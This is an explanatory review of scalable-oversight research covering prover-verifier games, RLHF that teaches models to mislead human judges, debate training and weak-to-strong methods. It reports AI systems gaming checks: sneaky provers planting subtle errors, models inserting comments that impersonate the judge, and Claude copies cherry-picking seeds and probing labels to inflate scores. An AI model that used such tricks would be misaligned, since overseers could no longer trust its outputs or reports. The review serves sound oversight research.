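1. The verifier compares pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct one higher. The researchers know the right answers and use them in this step.
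2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier through reinforcement learning.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state.

In each round, the verifier trains on the tricks that fooled it in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. In the ideal result, which real models only approach, the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts all its solutions (completeness). The verifier also rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (soundness).

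The reward depends on V′, the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

- If V′ is positive and the solution fits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 4, 3, 2 and −1. Subtracting the average, 2, gives V′ values of 2, 1, 0 and −3. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, the helpful prover gets 2 for the first and −1 for the second. It also gets −1 for each of the others, even if they are correct, because they were not convincing enough. The sneaky prover gets −2 for the first and 1 for the second.

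Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could probably distinguish their solutions without checking the mathematics.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example problem in which Aliya is three, a girl is three times Aliya's age, and the girl's father is five times the girl's age, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that the girl was 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the girl 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic was correct, so a reader had to go back to the question to find the mistake.

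### How well people could check the solutions

In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and left out four people who did no better than chance. The problems were at school level, so the contractors were weak supervisors mainly because they had little time.

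People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been with solutions from the model the prover started from, so the training did not make solutions easier to check than they were originally, but the prover now solved many more problems. The benefit of the training is clearer in comparison with a prover trained only to get the right answer. That prover's solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimized ones.

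Training for legibility limited the helpful prover's improvement in problem-solving to about half of what training for correctness alone achieved. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute for each solution. They labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. The sneaky prover had trained only to get mistakes past the small verifier, yet people also found those mistakes harder to spot, so the verifier's weaknesses correctly predicted theirs. This suggests that the small verifier and people in a hurry overlook similar flaws. The improvement on helpful solutions is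 less specific evidence, because it could simply mean that tidy writing suits any reader.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the pilot's design. People judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain why their accuracy fell, whereas practice would have raised it.

The pilot also included solutions from another scheme, in which the prover earned reward for any convincing solution, right or wrong. This scheme made the verifier better at identifying correct solutions, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over its three rounds. A researcher who looked only at the verifier would have counted both schemes as improvements, but only the one with helpful and sneaky roles showed a benefit for people. With only ten judges, the pilot could have missed a modest benefit from the other scheme.

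The verifier's size also mattered. When its original training had used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the later training became unstable and the solutions became repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A model standing in for a human supervisor can therefore be too weak to check solutions or too similar to the model it supervises.

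### Training that made people worse at judging

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models against three automatic substitutes for human approval, then had people judge the results. Two of the substitutes were reward models for story questions from QuALITY, where the trained model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. One reward model was trained on human judgements of such arguments, collected by Khan and colleagues, and the other on public votes on chatbot answers in Chatbot Arena.

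The third substitute was a simple rule that approved any computer program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. The rule was based on a pilot in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, an average of 34.

For the story questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which.

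| Task and substitute for human approval | Change in people's approval (points) | People's error rate, before → after (%) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model based on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

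Training hardly improved the models' correctness, but people approved of their output more often and made more mistakes in judging it. With the first reward model, people's error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten became less accurate (p = 0.049). In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's programs often failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic.

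The rule for judging programs was a good stand-in for people, as measured by how well its verdicts correlated with theirs. The correlation was 0.59, not far below the 0.63 between one person and another. Whether a program was actually correct had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts, so the rule predicted human approval better than correctness did. This also made the rule a dangerous target for training, because a program written to satisfy it was likely to satisfy people whether or not the program worked. A stand-in that reproduces people's mistakes can help researchers discover how a method will fail, but a model that trains against it can learn to exploit those mistakes.

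When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

### Whether a model judge would have shown the same failure

The answer key was enough to show that reward was rising while correctness was not, but finding out whether the wrong outputs could fool people required a human study. Models that exploit a reward model sometimes produce nonsense that a person would reject at once.

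Wen and colleagues did not report how a separate model judge would have rated the same outputs. For programs, a model that ran only two or three simple tests would probably have made much the same mistakes as the students, but one that wrote harder tests might have caught many of the faulty programs.

On the story questions, people had three minutes, which was too little time to read the passage properly. A language model can read the whole passage, and GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of Khan and colleagues' questions correctly when it had the story. A judge like that would probably have rejected most of the wrong answers, and a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that the training was fairly harmless. Similarly, in AlpacaFarm, over-optimization occurred with human labels but not with a single GPT-4 annotator. A model judge would need a handicap similar to the time limit to show the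 failure that Wen and colleagues found.

The reward models had a more severe handicap because they never saw the story. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports this from an examination of the code. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, and in 86% to 88% of cases that wasn't enough to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could increase its reward mainly by sounding correct.

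Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two models. The problem was milder in the programming experiment, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short.

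*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its set-up as ordinary practice, but the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* seriously weakens that claim. In a reply printed in the critique, the original team defends withholding the story from the reward model as a way to simulate people who lack the time to check a long text. But the human evaluators could at least search the story for evidence, so the reward model was a poor match for them.

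The finding that people made more mistakes after the training holds despite the critique. A model can therefore learn to mislead people by training against an automatic judge that has less information than they do. It is still unclear how often this happens when the judge has the information it needs.

### Debate training without human judges

Debate might prevent this kind of failure, because an opponent has a reason to point out misleading claims. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model rather than a person supplies the reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model that did not change during training. It supervised a model similar to the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash.

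In ordinary RLAIF, the larger model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique before the vote and earned the share of votes against the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and to train a third version for comparison.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% with ordinary RLAIF and 74.7% with debate, and reached 77.3% when an automatic answer checker supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, or (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6). Kenton and colleagues call this PGR, but they measure it from the peak of ordinary RLAIF rather than the judge's own accuracy, so the figure isn't comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

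The larger benefit of debate was that accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Under ordinary RLAIF, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This stability matters most on tasks without an answer key, where nobody can tell when to stop training.

The experiments had no human judges, so they do not show whether debate training would help human supervisors. Part of the gain might not carry over, judging by the exploits that debate prevented. Under ordinary RLAIF, the model learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. People would probably notice such comments, so they would have less need of a critic. The model also used an authoritative tone and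 skipped steps, which could plausibly work on people too.

Debate could also be exploited. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing ever longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. A limit that suits this judge might be too strict or too generous for human judges.

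The best number of turns also depended on the judge. The standard judge did no better when the solver could answer the critique. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. This weaker judge clearly did better when the solver could reply. Without a reply, the critic often won by inventing quotations from the solution, though a careful person could check those quotations against the solution itself.

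Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data, whereas people and a superhuman system may differ in ways that lead to other failures. They also argue that, in practice, each generation of models may judge the next. In that case, experiments with model judges would not need to predict results with people.

### Methods tuned to one pair of models

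Researchers can also fit a training method too closely to a stand-in. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes Anthropic's search for methods that raise PGR. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a combined 800 hours and reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with the human researchers' 0.23. Throughout, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base was the strong student. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

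The copies of Claude could submit as many attempts as they liked and saw the PGR for each one, so they could fit their methods to the test. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed their answer to a single question and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. On coding problems, some ran the programs instead of learning from the weak supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but a method can also overfit without cheating, because it suits the data and models used to select it.

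Two methods were tested on new kinds of task with the same pair of models. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human researchers' result on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on the student's knowledge from before training, which was much more limited for code.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, within the margin of error. Anthropic's announcement calls the method it tested the most effective, but the technical report calls it one of the best and gives its PGR in the original search as 0.78. If the technical report is right, Anthropic has not reported a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

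Both accounts of the Sonnet 4 test specify the student, the training system and the type of data (comparisons of how helpful chatbot answers were), but neither identifies who or what supplied the labels. Neither describes a comparison with non-expert human supervisors. The result therefore shows that a method tuned on one pair of models did not carry over to a new setting, but not whether such methods work with people.

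The method that failed tries to correct the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them. It first uses several prompts to get the untrained student's judgment of which answer is better. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on questions of that type, and combines this estimate with the student's judgment using Bayes' rule.

Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A and is right 60% of the time on such questions, while the student gives B an 80% chance of being better. The relative weights are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for B. The corrected label gives B a probability of 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 73%. If the student had no preference, A would keep the 60% probability implied by the supervisor's label. Something like this happened with Sonnet 4, whose initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that better questions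 would have drawn out stronger preferences.

A later project had more success at production scale, but on a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI researchers look for training methods and data that reduce failures such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. The AI researchers worked on the production model itself, so the result does not show that a method found on small models carries over to large ones.

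Replacing the small Qwen supervisor with people could cause further problems, because several of the successful methods depend on information about the supervisor or on the pattern of its mistakes.

| Method | PGR | How it uses the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe | 0.93 | Looks for a sign of truth in the student's internal activity, and gives more weight to labels that agree with it |
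| Label correction (tried on Sonnet 4) | 0.78 | Estimates which labels are wrong, partly from the supervisor's confidence |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps half of the labels, favouring those that fit the student's own sense of which examples are alike and those about which the supervisor was moderately confident |
| Two-phase training | 0.68 | Starts with the half of the labels about which the supervisor was most confident |

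All four methods use the supervisor's confidence. A small model gives a probability with every label, but people would have to rate their confidence separately, and their ratings might be more or less informative than the model's probabilities.

Overlap density may also keep consistent mistakes, because it tends to discard labels that differ from those of similar examples. That works well if mistakes are scattered, but people who consistently prefer the longer answer, as AlpacaFarm's annotators tended to, may mislabel similar examples in the same way. The small Qwen model probably has consistent biases too, but the search selected methods that worked despite that model's biases and never tested them against people's.

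## Weak-to-strong training on labels from non-experts

Several methods from Anthropic's search depend on how a small model makes mistakes, so they may not work with people's labels. Researchers could test this by training the same strong student with each of several methods, once on labels from non-experts and once on a small model's labels for the same questions. This would be a fuller version of the check with young children that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023. As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

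Researchers still test new methods mainly with model supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, used a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to supervise one with 14 billion. The closest evidence about human supervisors comes from a study that used both human and model supervisors, but on different tasks, and from research on mislabelled data.

### Small models and hurried workers

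Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, compared two ways of using a weak supervisor's judgement. In both, the supervisor first writes example answers, which the student learns to imitate, and then compares pairs of answers. DPO uses these comparisons to adjust the student directly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Iterative label refinement uses them to correct the examples:

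1. Split the examples into halves and train a copy of the student on each half.
2. Have each copy answer the questions in the other half. (On its own half, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had just learned.)
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace some of the examples where it prefers the new answer.
4. Train the student from scratch on the corrected examples, then repeat.

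The experiments with model supervisors covered mathematics problems, database queries and instruction-following. The supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the students had 7 or 70 billion. Refinement beat DPO in all four settings. DPO improved little or not at all on the initial training, and sometimes made the student worse.

In the human arm, online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, and up to a minute for each comparison. The student was Llama 3 70B. Refinement again performed best. One worker had described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another worker replaced this with the student's correct explanation.

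The model arm therefore ranked the two methods correctly, although with only two methods, the arms would agree half the time by chance. It underestimated DPO, which did improve the student when people made the comparisons. The student improved quickly and then levelled off with a weak penalty, and improved slowly with a strong one.

Ye and colleagues noticed that the human results most resembled those of the model experiment that used poor examples but perfect comparisons. The workers wrote hasty answers but could still recognize a better one. A model standing in for them would have to write poor answers but compare answers well, and a small model may do both badly.

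This difference matters for DPO because unreliable comparisons call for a strong penalty to prevent over-optimization. But a strong penalty also stops the student from changing enough to unlearn the mistakes it picked up from the examples. Refinement avoids this problem by retraining from scratch.

The two arms differed in more than the supervisor. The most similar task in the model arm included unsafe requests and used a 7-billion-parameter student. For that task, DPO trained only on the 15% of comparisons the small model was most confident about. GPT-4o, not people, scored the instruction-following students in both arms.

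### Crowd labels and machine labels for the same text

Research on mislabelled data offers a comparison of human and model labels that covers more methods and uses the same text for both. For *NoiseBench* (2024), Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik collected several sets of labels for the names of people, places, organizations and other entities in 5,885 sentences from news articles. One set came from crowdworkers and another from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

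The scores here are F1 scores, which combine the share of real names that a system finds with the share of its marked names that are correct. The crowd labels scored 63.4 and GPT-3.5's labels scored 54.4. The student was XLM-RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that scored 94.0 when trained on correct labels. With plain training, it scored 70.5 on the crowd labels and 62.6 on GPT-3.5's, in each case higher than the labels it learned from. The PGR was about 0.23 with the crowd and 0.21 with GPT-3.5, although the labels and the students were scored on different sentences.

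Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried six methods designed for training on flawed labels. The gains in the table are relative to plain training and were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Method | Crowd labels (F1) | Gain | GPT-3.5 labels (F1) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOND | 74.1 | +3.6 | 61.0 | −1.6 |
| Co-regularization | 72.2 | +1.7 | 62.2 | −0.4 |
| Plain training | 70.5 | | 62.6 | |
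| Confident learning | 70.0 | −0.5 | 61.8 | −0.9 |
| Meta self-refinement | 68.4 | −2.1 | 64.6 | +2.0 |
| Learning to reweight | 67.5 | −3.0 | 65.3 | +2.7 |
| CrossWeigh | 65.0 | −5.6 | 60.9 | −1.7 |

Spearman's correlation between the six methods' rankings with GPT-3.5 labels and with crowd labels is −0.09, and four of the six gains change sign. A researcher who relied on the GPT-3.5 results would choose learning to reweight, which gives more weight to labels that seem reliable. With crowd labels, that method scored 6.6 points below the best method and 3 points below plain training.

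Each score is an average of only three runs, and some scores varied a lot between runs. Learning to reweight had a spread of about 4 points on GPT-3.5's labels, so its first place there may be luck. The reversal for BOND is more reliable, because its spread was under 1 point with both sets of labels. Like the confidence loss, BOND trains the student partly on its own confident predictions.

The crowdworkers marked too few names, while GPT-3.5 marked too many. The text contained 9,685 names. The crowdworkers marked 7,188 in total, and 62% of their errors were omissions. GPT-3.5 marked 11,349, and 45% of its errors were words that were not names at all.

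However, the mismatch may have little to do with the difference between people and machines. The ranking of methods on the crowd labels also has a correlation of −0.09 with their ranking on labels from human experts. By the benchmark's measure, 37% of the crowd labels were noise, compared with 5.5% of the experts' and 46% of GPT-3.5's, so the amount of error may matter as much as its source. GPT-3.5 was also much larger than the student, unlike the small supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments.

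Machine labels look better in a medical example. In *Selective Fine-tuning on LLM-labeled Data May Reduce Reliance on Human Annotation*, Kumar, Amar and colleagues (2024) had six non-experts and Google's Gemini Pro label the same 2,800 tables from clinical trial plans by whether each set out the schedule of patient visits and tests. The two sets of labels agreed on 89.6% of tables. PaLM-2, an older Google model, did almost as well when trained on Gemini's labels as when trained on the human ones, once the researchers had removed tables on which Gemini gave inconsistent answers.

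Still, in 251 of the 290 disagreements, Gemini labeled the table a schedule and the person labeled it not a schedule. The annotators were not very weak supervisors, because they had done similar work before and could ask experts for help. Gemini was more capable than the student.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

The benefit of the confidence loss can depend on the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. In an invented example, a supervisor labels 100 true-or-false statements about physics and gets 70 right. If the 30 mistakes are random, a student can average them out and, in the ideal case, label every statement correctly.

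Now suppose that all 30 mistakes come from the belief that heavy objects fall faster than light ones even in a vacuum. Every label on that subject is wrong and the rest are right. The labels follow a consistent rule that includes the misconception, and a student that learns this rule will score 70%, the same as the supervisor.

The confidence loss can help in the second case, but only if the student is still confident in its correct answers. The loss mixes the weak label with the student's own rounded answer. Burns and colleagues start the weight of the student's answer at 0 and raise it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students.

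Suppose the supervisor labels a true statement false. If the student still predicts that the statement is true, the combined target is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and the student keeps its correct answer. If the student has already learned the supervisor's misconception, the target is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0 = 0, and the loss reinforces the mistake.

| The supervisor's 30 mistakes | Plain training (%) | Confidence loss (%) | Gain (points) |
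|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, and the student averages them out | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One misconception, which the student would learn late in training | 70 | 100 | +30 |
| One misconception, which the student learns early in training | 70 | 70 | 0 |

These are extreme cases, but the supervisor's accuracy is 70% in all of them. If a small model's mistakes fit the second row and people's fit the third, an experiment with the small model would show a large gain that would disappear with human supervisors. If the small model's mistakes were scattered and people's fit the second row, the experiment would miss a real benefit.

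The small models in Burns and colleagues' experiments seem to have been closest to the second row. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy, which requires correct answers to identify, raised PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. This suggests that the confidence loss was already preventing much of the late decline.

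People's mistakes might be closer to the third row, because a model trained on human writing could recognize a common misconception from a few labels. In *NoiseBench*, students began to memorize real labelling mistakes from the start of training, whether people or machines had made them. With artificial mistakes, the students went through an early period of fitting the correct labels better than the wrong ones. The confidence loss needs such a period, because otherwise the student has few correct answers of its own to reinforce.

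Artificial mistakes also did less harm than real ones in most cases. Merdjanovska and colleagues made versions of the labels in which each type of name was confused with the others about as often as in the real labels, but in random places. The student scored 72.4 on the imitation crowd labels and 70.5 on the real ones. For GPT-3.5's labels, the scores were 68.6 and 62.6. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports a similar gap for photographs, where people's mistakes depended on how the picture looked.

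Some human mistakes average out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. The model chose the moves to which it assigned the highest probability, which works somewhat like a vote among the players. This filters out one player's blunder, but not a blunder that most players would make.

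Newer weak-to-strong methods could also preserve a shared misconception. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the student's own answers to questions it seems able to answer and smooths the weak labels on the rest, so that similar questions get similar labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* starts training on examples where several weak models agree. Smoothing labels and starting with agreed examples should both remove scattered mistakes, but if people shared the belief about falling objects, similar questions would all have the same wrong label and the supervisors would agree on it.

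The confidence loss has another setting that could pass on people's biases. Burns and colleagues rounded the student's answers so that exactly half of each batch counted as true, which suited their balanced data. For other data, they suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's labels. The crowdworkers in *NoiseBench* marked about a quarter too few names, so a share based on labels like theirs would be too low.

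### Training on human labels and on none

If a student already knows the subject, it may do better without the supervisor's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called internal coherence maximization. The model searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

U = a × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and a is a weight. The search usually starts from eight random labels. At each step the model labels one more example, or reconsiders an earlier one, and fixes any contradictions. The search keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, to avoid getting stuck. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

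One test used pairs of chatbot answers, with each pair compared by one crowdworker. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these judgements agreed with the majority of four people on 65.5% of new pairs. It reached 65.2% when trained on labels from GPT-4o and 68.0% when trained on labels it had found itself. Plain training thus gave nearly the same result with a person or GPT-4o as the supervisor, but the study did not test whether other training methods would too.

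A second test used people as the weak supervisors. Five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs and 53.8% of the time on the 48 pairs intended for teaching the model. The model reached about 80% with either correct labels or its own, but scored lower when the researchers put the 48 human labels in its prompt instead. This is close to the experiment that Burns and colleagues wanted, but it used few labels and only one way of learning from them.

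Ignoring the supervisor works only when the student can guess what the task is. In another test, the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to discover this preference, and its labels were no better than chance. With even unreliable human labels, it could have found the right rule.

A method that doesn't use the supervisor's labels produces the same student in both arms of a matched experiment, but its gain over plain training can still differ. If plain training produces a student that is 60% accurate with a small model as supervisor and 75% accurate with people, a label-free student that is 70% accurate will be 10 points better than plain training in the first arm and 5 points worse in the second. The ranking of methods can therefore change just because the people are better supervisors than the small model.

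Wen, Ankner and colleagues also compared the model's own labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. The model did better with its own labels, even though random mistakes should be easier to average out. The researchers suspect that its own labels fitted its understanding of the task. The model was also learning from examples in a prompt, and there may have been too few of them for random mistakes to average out. So whether random mistakes do less harm depends on the student model and how it learns, as well as on the labels.

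### What the student takes from its supervisor

A supervisor can be useful because it knows things that the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are after allowing for their accuracy. For yes/no answers without probabilities, the formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

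The expected agreement is how often two models with those accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than that, and a higher κ means their mistakes are more alike.

Suppose a student would get 90 of 100 questions right and its supervisor gets 70 right. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. If the supervisor misses all ten questions that the student misses, plus twenty more, it can't correct any of the student's mistakes, yet they agree on 80% of the questions and κ is about 0.41. If the supervisor gets those ten right and misses thirty others, it could correct every mistake the student makes with the same overall accuracy, but they agree on only 60% and κ is about −0.18.

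Goel and colleagues trained students with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor. If this also holds for human supervisors, people might teach a model more than an equally accurate small model could, because their knowledge probably overlaps less with the student's. Experiments with small models would then underestimate the results with people. But if students easily copy people's misconceptions, that would make the experiments overestimate those results. The study used only models as supervisors, so it does not show which effect is larger.

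The study also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they improve. A researcher who picks a more capable stand-in to match people's accuracy may therefore end up with one that the student can learn less from.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. They study students that learn in a linear way, such as a simple model fitted on top of fixed features, and measure mistakes by average squared error. In the simplest case, the student's error has two parts:

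student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error because it cannot express that error. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student would have these errors if its error with correct labels were 2 and it inherited 1 of the supervisor's 5 points in the first situation and 4 in the second.

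Li and Cai construct two cases with the same questions, supervisors' answers and trained students, but different correct answers. A student's error is 3 points lower than its supervisor's in one case and 1 point higher in the other, and collecting more unlabelled questions wouldn't help a researcher tell which case applies. A researcher with labels from people and from a small model therefore can't tell which set will train the better student just from where the labels agree. They also need some correct answers, though a small number can be enough.

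Li and Cai did not test human supervisors either. Their results apply to people in principle, since the mathematics does not depend on who wrote the labels, but only if every supervisor trains the same linear student. The confidence loss breaks this condition because it rounds the student's own answers and feeds them back into training. The theory can explain why equally accurate supervisors produce different results under plain training, but it does not predict whether the confidence loss would help more with people or with a small model.

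## How firm the human results are

If researchers repeated a study with human supervisors, they might get a different result, and no model could match both. The comparisons so far still treat the human result as the standard that a model should match. Most studies with non-expert supervisors are small, and their results also depend on what the participants already know, how much they trust the AI system and how well it argues.

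### People chatting with an unreliable model

One of the best-known positive results comes from an early test of sandwiching, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions and could ask anything of a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic that often got the questions wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed per question.

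| | MMLU (%) | QuALITY (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |

On both tasks, people with the assistant did much better than people alone, and about 10 points better than the model with its best prompting.

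The study was meant as a proof of concept, and its figures are rough. Four people per task answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues had hired five per task but excluded one from each, because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided and so weren't weak supervisors. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system could do. Their accuracy hardly improved over time, though.

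The gains of 18 and 28 points over unaided people are too large to come from an easier set of questions. The lead over the best-prompted model is less certain, because with 100 questions the human score has a standard error of up to about 4 points, not counting differences between participants.

The assistant also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the combined vote had a confidence of 99%, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

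### Answering what one knows and deferring otherwise

Participants said it helped to cross-examine the assistant, for example by restarting the conversation and asking again. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, checked this against the transcripts. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A replication by Bowman's team with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

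Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain may come from the simple strategy of answering the question if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the assistant's. This strategy doesn't require any skill at spotting the assistant's mistakes.

A rough calculation shows that participants could have reached their MMLU score by accepting the assistant's answer whenever they would otherwise have guessed. Each question had four options, so a person who scores 57.2% alone might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57). If this person accepts the assistant's answers instead of guessing, and 57.2% of those answers are right, the score rises to about 76% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572), close to the 75.4% that participants scored.

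The calculation is generous because it assumes that people always recognize what they know and that the assistant does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the ones they can. The transcripts don't prove that people deferred either, because people may have talked longer about harder questions.

If people did use this strategy, it will stop working as oversight when models improve. A person who follows it improves on the assistant only on questions where they know the answer and the assistant is wrong. In the example, where the person knows 43% of the answers, they add 18 points to an assistant that is right 57% of the time, but 2 points to one that is right 95% of the time (0.43 × 0.05). If the assistant can answer every question the person can, the person adds nothing. On the questions the person can't answer, where they most need a way to catch mistakes, they accept all of the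 assistant's mistakes.

The strategy does not explain the QuALITY result. The stories were unfamiliar, so participants had few answers of their own to fall back on. They described asking the assistant for quotations and then searching the story for them, which let them check its answers. The number of messages was also about 4.5 whether participants ended up right or wrong.

A small model from the same family as the assistant may have little information that the assistant lacks, so it would gain little from the strategy. An experiment that used this model as a stand-in for people could miss the gain that people had on MMLU. But that gain depends on people knowing things the assistant doesn't, which may be less common with future systems, so the small model might be the better guide to supervising them.

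### Growing confidence in wrong answers

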